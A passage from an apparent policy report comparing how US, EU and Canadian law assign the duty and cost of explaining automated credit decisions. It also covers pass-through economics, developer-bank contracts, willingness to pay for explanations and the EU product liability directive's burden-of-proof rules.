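Colorado also places duties directly on the developer, which ECOA does not. The developer must give the bank documentation on the system's intended uses, the categories of training data, its known limitations and how to carry out a human review. It must also supply whatever the bank reasonably needs for its own notices. It can withhold trade secrets but must tell the bank when it does.

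This duty has two gaps. First, it applies only when the developer marketed, configured or sold the system for such decisions, so a bank that builds a lending tool on a general-purpose language model may get nothing from that model's developer. Byte Back reports that the draft rules extend obligations to "midstream developers", which could include a company that turns such a model into a lending product. The second gap hurts the applicant more. The bank has to give her details about the system and its data only if it received them from the developer, so she won't get anything the developer lawfully withholds.

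The Colorado General Assembly also limited what the two firms can agree in their contract. If a refused applicant sues under state anti-discrimination law, the court divides fault between the developer and the bank according to each firm's share in the violation. A contract term is void if it makes one firm pay the damages for the other's discriminatory conduct. Without this rule, a large developer could make every client bank reimburse it for harm caused by the developer's own model. A contract can still protect the developer in this way if the developer supplied the required documentation and the bank used the system for something the developer never intended.

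Firms can still shift the cost of explanations despite the ban. In a contract, the bank can agree to pay extra for an explanation function, or the developer can agree to pay a penalty for late documentation. Both sides can also take out insurance.

### Will anyone enforce it in January?

Colorado's attorney general has to adopt the detailed rules by 1 January 2027. His office published a draft on 11 August 2026 and a revised one on 6 October, ahead of a hearing on 26 October (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) reports that the office asked for views on how to divide responsibilities when deployers rely on tools that outside vendors operate.

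Business groups want more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that firms get at least twelve months after the final rules appear, and objected that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. The attorney general's office offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber represents the firms that would pay, but it is right that such a promise does not bind the office later. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked instead for stronger rules.

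A lawsuit may matter more than the rules. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the federal government moved to join the case. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes this as the first time federal authorities had joined a challenge to a state AI law. On 27 April the court approved a joint request from xAI and the attorney general to suspend enforcement. The order also applies to any replacement passed in the same session, which includes the new law. It protects firms from enforcement over anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues.

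Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the suspension was still in place in October. Its end date is unclear. Davis Wright Tremaine gave 11 June, 28 days after the governor signed the replacement, as the last day for xAI to file a new request. But according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the order also allows a filing within 28 days of the final rules, which could push the ruling well into 2027.

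Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and applicants cannot sue under it, so if the suspension continues into January, nobody will be able to enforce Colorado banks' duty to explain. Once the suspension ends, banks face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, though until 2030 most will first get 60 days to correct a violation. The legislature budgeted for two-fifths of a full-time position to carry out the law, so enforcement will cost taxpayers little and will probably be limited.

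### California's rules

California's rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, but to fewer firms. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules do not apply to a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Colorado has no size threshold and also covers tools that only assist a human.

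Where the rules apply, a person can ask what the system is for, how it processed her information to reach its output and how the business used that output. With some exceptions, the business must also let her opt out of the automated decision or appeal it to a human. A business can therefore choose between paying for explanations and paying staff to make the decisions properly, and staff may well be cheaper for a firm that makes few decisions.

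California's rules list lending among the decisions they cover, but they will rarely help a refused loan applicant. The state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes most of a bank's loan file. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, expects Colorado's rules to have a wider influence, partly because they apply to data that California exempts.

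### Who answers for a credit score in the European Union

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, places the duty to explain on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. If a decision with serious effects is based solely on automated processing, the person can ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller normally has one month to reply and cannot charge for the answer.

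The word "solely" used to leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay and sells them to banks. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only advised the banks, and that they made the decisions.

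The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. SCHUFA then owes the applicant the explanation. The Court was worried that she would otherwise get an explanation from neither firm, because SCHUFA would refer her to the bank and the bank would generally not know how the score was produced.

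American law handles the same situation almost the opposite way. In its FCRA notice, the lender must tell the applicant that the credit bureau did not make the decision and cannot give her the specific reasons for it. The bureau must still disclose her score and its key factors if she asks, but the lender must give the reasons for the refusal.

The SCHUFA judgment does not move the duty onto every company that supplies a model. SCHUFA holds data on millions of people and calculates their scores for its own business. In the loan example, the bank enters the applicant's details into a model it bought, so the bank is the controller. A developer that only sells the software, or runs it on the bank's instructions, is probably not a controller, but if it handles the data for the bank, it must help the bank answer requests. Two applicants refused loans after being scored by the same kind of model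 could therefore have to ask different firms for an explanation. The judgment also leaves room for dispute about how heavily a bank must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it.

A later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), settled most of what the explanation must contain. This was the case of the woman refused a phone contract, and the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Sending her the algorithm or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. The company can work this out fairly cheaply for a scoring model.

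The Court also restricted trade secrecy as a defence. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must show that part to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the person seeking the explanation. Austrian law had generally excluded access to trade secrets, but the Court ruled that a member state may not settle the question in advance. The company can still keep its secret if the authority or court agrees, but taxpayers pay for the review.

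Borrowers have a further right that applies even when a decision is not solely automated. An EU directive on consumer credit (2023/2225), which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans up to €100,000. If a lender uses automated processing to assess an applicant's ability to repay, the applicant can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment and for a human to review it. The directive puts this duty on the lender, even if a credit agency produced the score.

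### When the AI Act's right to an explanation begins

The AI Act splits the work between the developer and the deployer, in this case the bank. Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that the bank can interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover, where applicable, the system's ability to explain its results. Under Article 26, the bank must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them. Article 86 lets a refused applicant ask the bank what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if the decision was not fully automated.

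The dates are confusing. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. The new dates are:

| Rules | Original date | New date |
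|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring, including Articles 13 and 26 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, the right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and the amendment did not mention it. The law firm Steptoe notes that duties not specifically amended keep their old dates. So on paper, people in the EU have had the right since August 2026.

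In practice, they cannot use the Article 86 right before 2 December 2027. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the provision that classifies systems as high-risk. The transitional rules lead to the same result. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use when the postponed rules start, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. This includes every credit model now in use, so none of them can be the subject of an Article 86 request before then.

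Many borrowers will wait longer for a right to an explanation. Under the plain wording of the transitional rule, a bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 and never changes its design would never have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. Cobalt, another law firm, points out that the amending regulation does not define it. The preamble to the original Act equates it with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the developer did not plan for in the original compliance assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. That definition is hard to apply to an old model that never had such an assessment. Banks retrain credit models regularly, and it is unclear whether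 retraining on newer data would bring a model under the Act.

The delay matters less to refused borrowers than to job applicants. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR and the consumer credit directive give borrowers much of that right. Job applicants have less protection because employers usually have a recruiter look at the scores, which can take the decision outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, and the consumer credit directive doesn't apply to hiring.

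### Canada's approach through bank supervision

Canada's federal banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), starts from the risks that models pose to the bank itself. Its Guideline E-23, published in September 2025, explicitly covers AI and applies from 1 May 2027 to banks, insurers and other federally regulated financial institutions. OSFI tells them to document, validate and monitor their models throughout their use, with more effort for riskier ones. Institutions are responsible for the models they buy as well as those they build.

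The guideline requires the bank to satisfy OSFI that it understands its model well enough for the way it uses it. OSFI does not supervise the software company, so the bank must get the necessary information through its contract or do without the model. The guideline gives the refused applicant no right to a letter explaining the decision, but a bank that can explain its model to a supervisor has already paid for much of the work needed to write one.

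Quebec has given individuals a right to an explanation since September 2023. A business there that makes a decision entirely by automated means must, on request, tell the person the reasons and main factors that led to it. Banks generally fall under federal privacy law instead, so the borrower in the example would have this right only if she had applied to another kind of lender.

### The cheapest explainer

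In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally charge the cost of an accident to whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The same test can show whether the law charges the right party for an explanation. It works better when applied separately to each task involved in explaining a decision, because no single firm can do all of them most cheaply.

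The developer can work out how each input affects the score at the lowest cost, because it knows the model and does the work once for all its clients. Only the bank knows its cut-off, its fixed rules and its final decision, and it already has the applicant's address. A credit bureau can most easily trace where a recorded debt came from. The applicant often knows best whether the debt is hers, but she can only say so if someone tells her it affected the decision.

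Dividing the work between a model's developer and the banks that use it can save a lot of money. In the earlier credit-model example, preparing and checking reasons took 60 days and cost €30,000 for each version of the model. If 200 banks use the same model and each does all the work itself, they spend €6 million in total. But suppose 50 of the 60 days concern the model and only ten concern the bank's own products and rules. The developer could then do its part once for €25,000, and each bank could do the rest for €5,000. The total would be €1,025,000, about a sixth as much.

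The table compares the rules that could apply to the refused loan.

| Rules | Who must explain | What the model's developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | The lender | Nothing |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | The deployer | Supply documentation and what the deployer needs for its notices, except trade secrets |
| GDPR | The controller, which can be a credit agency | Help with requests if it handles the data for the bank |
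| AI Act | The deployer | Make the output interpretable and supply instructions |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | The institution, to its supervisor | Nothing directly |

ECOA makes the lender bear the cost of every task, including those the developer could do for a fraction of the price. A bank can avoid this by choosing a developer that supplies reasons with its scores, as sellers of traditional credit scores do. But few of the companies in the Stanford tests offered reasons, so lenders cannot count on finding such a developer. Small banks with little bargaining power are the most likely to repeat work that someone else has already done.

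A clear advantage of ECOA is that the lender must give reasons whatever the developer does, so it has a strong motive to demand the developer's help or avoid models it cannot explain. Canada's guideline creates similar pressure through the supervisor. Colorado's division of labour looks closer to the ideal, but the state weakened it by excusing the bank from passing on details it never received. The applicant then goes without those details and, with no access to the model, is the least able to work out what happened.

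The SCHUFA judgment passes the test for scores a credit agency produces, because the agency knows how it calculated them and can build one explanation system for all its clients. It fits less well when the score is only part of the decision. The agency can tell an applicant why her score was low, but not whether the bank would have lent to her with a slightly better one, so she may need to write to both the agency and the bank.

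The AI Act comes closest to assigning each party the task it does best, since Article 13 requires the developer to provide the means of interpretation and Article 86 requires the bank to answer the applicant. The bank is not excused if the developer sent it nothing. However, Article 13 does not require every system to produce reasons for individual decisions, and the transitional rule could exempt many existing models for years.

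All these rules fit scoring models better than language models. A bank cannot inspect a closed language model, yet if it adapts a general-purpose system to assess borrowers, it can become the "provider" under the AI Act and take on the developer's duties as well as its own. The model's original developer must give the bank some documentation of its abilities and limits, but does not have to explain why the model recommended refusing a particular applicant.

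## How prices and contracts pass the cost on

A bank pays first for explaining a refused loan, because the law usually requires the bank to give the explanation. Whether it bears the cost in the end depends on what it can charge borrowers and on its contract with the model's developer. Economists have worked out in detail the theory of how such costs are passed on, mostly for taxes, but hardly anyone has measured who ends up paying for explanations of AI decisions.

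### How a competitive market splits a cost

In the earlier example, the bank spent €6,000 explaining refusals and granted 600 loans, so explanations cost it €10 per loan. Suppose many competing lenders all have this cost and charge a fee of €200 per loan. How much of the €10 borrowers pay depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the number of loans people want falls when the fee rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the number of loans lenders offer rises when they keep 1% more per loan.

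Williams, Durand and colleagues (2014), in *Cost pass-through*, a report for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, derive the split from the condition that the number of loans people want must equal the number lenders offer. If the fee is p and each loan costs the lender an extra t, the lender keeps p − t, so:

$$D(p) = S(p - t)$$

D is the number of loans people want and S the number lenders offer. When t rises a little, both numbers have to change by the same amount. Solving for the change in the fee gives the share of the cost that buyers pay, with both elasticities written as positive numbers:

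$$\text{buyers' share} = \frac{\text{elasticity of supply}}{\text{elasticity of supply} + \text{elasticity of demand}}$$

If the elasticity of supply is 4 and the elasticity of demand is 1, borrowers pay 80% of the cost. The fee rises by €8 to €208, and lenders keep €198. Because the fee is 4% higher, people want 4% fewer loans. Lenders keep 1% less per loan, so they also offer 4% fewer. The earlier example had the same pass-through but assumed that all 600 borrowers stayed. Here, 24 of them would go without a loan. If borrowers had better alternatives and their elasticity was also 4, they would pay only half the cost.

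The split would be the same if the law charged borrowers instead. If each borrower had to pay €10 to a separate explanation service, lenders would have to cut their fee to €198, and the borrower would again pay €208 in total. *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2013) extends this principle to markets with imperfect competition. But the principle assumes the cost is fixed. Moving the duty to whoever can explain most cheaply can reduce the total cost, even though it doesn't change how buyers and sellers divide each euro.

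The formula also assumes that every lender has the same cost. Williams and colleagues point out that in a perfectly competitive market, a firm cannot pass on a cost that only it has, because its customers would go to a rival. Suppose most lenders use simple points tables and spend €4 per loan on explanations, while one lender uses a black-box model and spends €10. At 80% pass-through, the market fee rises by €3.20. The black-box lender has to absorb the other €6.80, unless its better predictions save it that much in bad loans.

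### When sellers have market power

Few markets for AI systems have enough sellers to fit the formula. Suppose a single developer sells credit decisions to small lenders. Nobody would buy at €10 per decision, and sales rise in a straight line as the price falls. If each decision costs the developer €2, its most profitable price is €6, halfway between €2 and €10. If explanations add €1 to that cost, the most profitable price rises to €6.50. A monopolist with a straight demand line and a constant cost per unit always passes on half of a cost increase.

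Other demand curves give different results. If the elasticity of demand is 2 at every price, the most profitable price is twice the cost, so the same €1 raises the price by €2. *Pass-through in a concentrated industry* (Miller, Osborne and Sheu, 2017) studied 30 years of data on American cement and found that producers also passed on more than 100% of changes in fuel costs.

Economists disagree about whether competition raises pass-through. In many of the models that Williams and colleagues reviewed, competition raises the pass-through of costs that affect the whole industry, unless demand is very strongly curved. *Does competition increase pass-through?* (Ritz, 2019) finds the opposite when each additional unit costs firms even slightly more to produce than the last. A regulator therefore can't assume that a dominant developer will absorb the cost of explanations because its profits are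 large, or that it will pass on the full cost.

### Fixed costs and small firms

The €10 per loan enters the fee because a bank that handles more applications has to explain more refusals. Documentation and validation costs don't rise with the number of applications, because firms do this work once per version.

Suppose these fixed costs come to €100,000 a year. A lender that makes 500 decisions a year pays €200 per decision, while one that makes 500,000 pays 20 cents. The small lender cannot add €200 to its price when its large rival needs to add only 20 cents. The fixed cost also would not change the small lender's most profitable price, since it pays the same €100,000 whatever it charges, so the money comes out of its profit. If it earns €150 per decision before the fixed cost, it makes €75,000 a year and loses €25,000 after paying. It needs at least 667 decisions a year to stay in business.

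Customers may still pay in the end. If enough small lenders leave the market, the rest face less competition and can raise their prices by more than 20 cents. Large lenders could then gain more from the rule than the €100,000 a year it costs them.

Developers face a large fixed cost. Based on figures from Renda and colleagues, a developer with ten employees would spend about €177,000 to €252,000 in the first year to set up a quality management system and bring one product to market. That is at least €17,700 per employee, compared with €2,644 to €4,015 in a firm of 100. The first-year total includes €62,400 for one full-time person to look after the system, whatever the size of the firm.

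They expect the initial spending to deter new firms more than existing ones, which have already made their investment. They also acknowledge that they did not price the revenue a firm loses while it must wait for its product to be certified. That loss, too, is harder on a start-up with one product than on a company with income from others.

A small lender can avoid most of the fixed cost by buying a model from a developer that has already paid it and can spread it over many clients. A small developer can spread that cost only by finding more customers or selling itself to a bigger firm.

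### The equal-thirds assumption

When a developer sells to a bank and the bank lends to borrowers, the pass-through rates multiply. If the developer passes 80% of a cost on to the bank, and the bank passes on half of that, borrowers pay 40%, the bank 40% and the developer 20%.

In the EU's 2021 cost study, Renda and colleagues assumed, without estimating any of these rates, that costs would move down the chain and end up "shared equally between developers, deployers and end users". They needed some assumption to divide the total among 17 industries, because the IT industry would otherwise have appeared to bear a disproportionate share. But they gave no evidence for equal shares, which would occur only if the developer happened to pass on exactly two-thirds of the cost and the deployer exactly half of what reached it.

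The assumption also conflicts with another one in the same study. To value an AI system, Renda and colleagues assumed a competitive market in which prices just cover developers' costs. A developer in that market has no profit from which to pay a third of the cost, so it must pass on the whole cost or leave the market.

None of this changes the study's cost per system. It does mean that nobody should cite the study as evidence of who will pay.

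### What happened to costs under the GDPR

The closest measured case is the GDPR, which also requires firms to keep records and answer requests from individuals. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares EU firms with similar US firms, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data than the US firms and did 15% less computing.

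Demirer and colleagues inferred how much the GDPR adds to the cost of a gigabyte of data, since invoices don't show it. They first estimated how firms adjust their mix of data and computing when cloud prices change. They then calculated how much more expensive data must have become to explain the change in EU firms' mix, after allowing for prices and for the trend among American firms. In the 2026 revision of their paper, the average estimated increase was 22.4%, but it varied with the size of the firm.

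| Size of firm, by number of employees | Increase in the cost of data |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 29% |
| Second fifth | 27% |
| Middle fifth | 23% |
| Fourth fifth | 19% |
| Largest fifth | 14% |

The gap appears even though the figures cover only variable costs, which grow with the amount of data. Small firms may therefore be at a disadvantage even on these costs, which the €100,000 example leaves out, perhaps because large firms have better tools and staff for handling each request. Including fixed costs, such as hiring a data protection officer, would almost certainly widen the gap.

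The effect on total costs was much smaller, since most firms spend little on data. Demirer and colleagues estimated that variable production costs rose by 0.08% in manufacturing, 0.16% in services and 0.62% in software, or about €18.1 billion a year across the three. These estimates depend on rougher assumptions than the 22.4%. The method also attributes to the GDPR anything else that shifted EU firms away from data at the time, and the sample excludes multinationals. Above all, Demirer and colleagues measured what firms paid, not what they charged, so their results cannot show how much of the cost reached customers.

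Suppliers can lose business without any change in price. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising and other technology services. In the week after enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began, the websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

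A bank that buys AI systems might behave similarly. Checking even a small supplier's documentation takes time, so the easiest way to save time is to drop the suppliers it uses least. But Johnson and colleagues found that the overall effects on vendors had faded by the end of 2018 and persisted only in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Replacing a credit model is also much harder than dropping a website tool, so a bank would probably react more slowly and find it harder to go back.

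### What developers and banks agree in their contracts

A bank that buys its credit model from a developer settles by contract part of how the two split the cost of explaining decisions. Outsiders rarely see the terms. Berger and von Garrel (2023), in *How to design a value-based Chatbot for the manufacturing industry*, note that firms usually negotiate business software prices case by case and publish little about them. Outsiders can work out what the main clauses do, but they can't count how often developers agree to them.

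A developer may include reasons with the score or charge extra for them. In the earlier credit-model example, the model's share of the work cost €25,000 for a bank working alone, but €125 per client for a developer serving 200 banks. Any price between those two figures leaves both sides better off. A large bank may get the reasons free with the model. A small bank with no other supplier may pay close to €25,000, in which case the developer keeps nearly all the savings from doing the work once. A law that makes the developer include the reasons would stop it from charging for them separately, but not from raising the price of the model.

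Documentation clauses specify what the developer must hand over and when. The bank needs new documents with each version, so if the clause covers only the original sale, the bank has to repeat the work after every update. Audit clauses let the bank, or someone it hires, examine the system. At the BSI rates mentioned earlier, a three-day assessment costs €13,068, which is hard to justify on a contract worth €50,000 a year. If the developer commissions one assessment and shares the report with 200 clients, the cost per client is about €65.

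If the law doesn't require the developer to provide this help, a bank can get it only by bargaining. McLaughlin (2026), in *If AI transparency rules weaken, enterprise tech teams will inherit the risk*, argues that weaker transparency rules shift accountability to the businesses that use AI. ECOA already puts American lenders in roughly that position.

A liability cap in the contract limits what the developer owes the bank for mistakes, often to the fees the bank paid over the previous year. Suppose the bank pays €50,000 a year, and a fault in the developer's software puts the wrong reasons for decisions into 4,000 letters. If correcting the letters and settling complaints costs €300,000, the bank can recover at most €50,000 under such a cap and bears at least €250,000 itself.

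An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other firm. The developer might cover the bank if the developer's reason codes are false, and the bank might cover the developer if the bank uses the model for something the instructions rule out. A generous indemnity is worth little if the cap also applies to it, or if the developer is a start-up with no money to pay. Colorado's new law limits what the two firms can agree to by voiding terms that make one firm pay for the other's discrimination.

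Fixed contract terms can also hold back pass-through in the short run, as Williams and colleagues note. If a developer signs a three-year contract at a fixed price and a new documentation duty begins after one year, the developer bears the cost for the remaining two years, unless the contract lets it reopen the price when the law changes. Prices can therefore look unaffected by a new rule and then jump when contracts come up for renewal.

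### Will anyone pay extra for an explanation?

If customers valued explanations enough, firms could sell them at a profit and no law would need to require them. Researchers have tested this with conjoint studies, in which people choose repeatedly between imaginary products that differ in price and other features. Their choices show how much of one feature they would give up for another.

*Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2022) examined what more than 1,000 people in Germany valued in personal AI assistants. Respondents valued explanations, but even minor costs cancelled out their appeal. They hardly cared how much energy an assistant used.

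Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) describes a similar study in Japan whose results seem more encouraging. In it, 833 adults chose between assistants that differed in transparency, user satisfaction, monthly cost and energy use, and transparency had the largest effect on their choices. But the lead researcher, Tomohiro Ioku, also called cost a strong factor and transparency a secondary concern for many consumers. Both statements can be true because the measured importance of a feature depends on how widely the researchers vary it. For example, getting a full explanation instead of none may outweigh a small difference in price but not a large one.

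Actual purchases are better evidence of what people will pay for than hypothetical choices. Bitkom's German survey *Zahlungsbereitschaft für KI hat sich erhöht* (2026) found that 13% of AI users paid for at least one AI service, up from 8% a year earlier. Paying users spent an average of €20 a month, and their main reason for paying was access to more capable models.

Business buyers may be more willing to pay for explanations. Berger and von Garrel asked 162 people at German manufacturers, most of them managers, to choose between versions of a chatbot for employees. The model accounted for €25 of the price per 1,000 requests if it did not explain itself, €50 if it gave basic statistical explanations and €100 if it explained how it reached its conclusions. Participants liked the €100 version best, even after allowing for its price, and disliked the one without explanations. The difference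 between those two versions is 7.5 cents per request. However, participants spent no real money, and almost half agreed to buy in all ten rounds, which Berger and von Garrel concede could mean that the prices were too low.

All of these people were choosing a tool for themselves or their staff. A loan applicant does not choose the bank's model, and she would have to pay for an explanation before knowing whether she would need one. In the earlier example, the bank refuses 40% of applicants and spends €15 explaining each refusal, or €6 per application. Suppose she would value the reasons for a refusal at €50. If she knew she had a 40% chance of refusal, it would make sense to pay up to €20 in advance. If she thinks the chance is only 10%, she will pay no more than €5, which does not cover the bank's €6 cost.

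## How liability rules and insurers charge for opaque systems

Few customers will pay extra for an explanation in advance, but a firm that cannot explain its system may pay later, if the system harms someone who then sues. How much it pays depends on the burden of proof, which decides who loses when neither side can show what happened. In that situation, the injured person loses if she has to show why the system failed, but wins if the seller has to show that it worked properly.

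### What the burden of proof is worth

Suppose a company sells an app that uses a neural network to tell people with diabetes how much insulin to take. Each year 100 users end up in hospital after following its advice, and each loses €10,000. The app caused half of these cases and ordinary illness caused the rest, but no user knows which half she is in. An expert could find out for €6,000, which she would not get back. Her expected gain from suing is half of €10,000, or €5,000, so she does not sue, and the company pays nothing for the 50 injuries it caused.

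If courts instead blame the app unless the company proves otherwise, a company that cannot reconstruct the app's advice loses all 100 cases. It pays €1 million, half of it for injuries the app did not cause. Logs and a method for explaining each dose would let the company win 50 of those cases, so they are worth up to €500,000 a year to it. Under the first rule, they were worth nothing to the company and might even have helped users win.

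### How the new EU directive divides the burden

EU law will soon move partway from the first rule to the second. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the 1985 product liability rules and explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter use after 8 December 2026. A correction in May changed this date from 9 December. The 1985 rules will still apply to older products.

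The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. She does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

If the product is opaque, she can start by asking the court for evidence, provided she has enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as her hospital records and the dose the app recommended. The court then orders the company to hand over relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. It can also order the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update by a law firm that advises companies, notes that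 this may mean compiling a new presentation instead of handing over existing documents. In that case, the company would be paying for something close to an explanation.

The directive also lets her win some points without proving them:

| What has to be established | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose the relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
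| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | A defect |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption matters most for black-box models, because technical complexity can make proof excessively difficult. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, the directive's preamble requires the claimant to give arguments for this difficulty, but not to prove it or to explain the AI system's specific characteristics.

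She still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. She probably can if the app recommended three times her usual dose for no apparent reason, but if the dose was normal and the app has an excellent safety record, she will not win just because the app is opaque. The company can rebut any presumption, for example by showing from its logs that she had entered the wrong weight.

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer of an opaque system might try to use this defence by arguing that nobody can fully read a neural network. That argument looks weak, because testing can reveal that an app recommends dangerous doses even if nobody can say why. Member states may also exclude the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do so.

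No contract can limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person. Firms can still divide the cost among themselves through indemnities, and the directive allows a manufacturer to give up its claim against a small company that supplied faulty software for its product.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than property used only for work, and the loss of private data. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, it doesn't cover money that a customer loses through an AI agent, and it doesn't cover the cost of a wrongly refused loan either. The directive therefore raises the cost of opacity for an insulin app but not for a credit model.

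### Which countries are ready

Member states have to turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will probably be late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress, including Spain and Portugal. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, according to the practitioner's article *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not put a bill to parliament by 4 December.

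The delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Until a country that missed the deadline passes its law, people injured there may have to rely on the old rules, which give them less help with proof.

The burden may also vary between countries that transpose the directive on time. The directive forbids stricter or more lenient national rules, except where it allows them. Yet Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals word the "excessive difficulties" test less demandingly, which could make the presumption easier to obtain. Courts may have to decide whether that is lawful. They will also have to settle when a software error justifies compensation at all, as *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) notes about the German law.

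### The withdrawn directive and the Commission's sums

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have come closer to helping the refused applicant. It covered claims based on fault, which could have included discrimination by a recruitment system. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's breach of its duties caused what the AI system did.

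The European Commission reasoned that a party who might be liable has some influence over the system and often understands it already, so that party can prove more cheaply than the victim how the system reached a result. According to draft assessment figures in the Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022), easing the burden of proof would save a victim about €2,000 per case and cost a business defendant between €200 and €1,600. The total cost of proof would therefore fall by €400 to €1,800 per case.

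In the draft, the Commission also assumed that the part of liability premiums that covers AI risks would rise by 15%, or between €5.35 million and €16.1 million a year across the EU. That implies those premiums had totalled only about €36 million to €107 million a year. The Commission considered the increase fair because it represents compensation that victims would otherwise not receive.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, was not convinced by the numbers. It pointed out that the supporting study had not modelled the options in the draft. It also found too little support for the claim that businesses would gain more from legal certainty than they would pay, a claim that seemed to contradict businesses' own views. There was no data on injuries because most of the technology was not yet on the market.

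The reasoning is more convincing than the figures, but it applies better to developers than to deployers. A bank that rents a closed language model may have to hire an expert, as the applicant would, or persuade the developer to help. The Commission acknowledged that a defendant's costs would vary widely depending on how well the defendant knew the system.

The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

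Some applicants can also rely on equality law. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that if employees couldn't tell how their employer set their wages, and women earned less on average across a relatively large group of employees, the employer had to prove that it was not discriminating. EU rules on sex and race discrimination now shift the burden of proof similarly, including for services such as loans. But an applicant must first present some evidence of discrimination, and an individual seldom has statistics about how other applicants were treated.

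### AI exclusions in American policies

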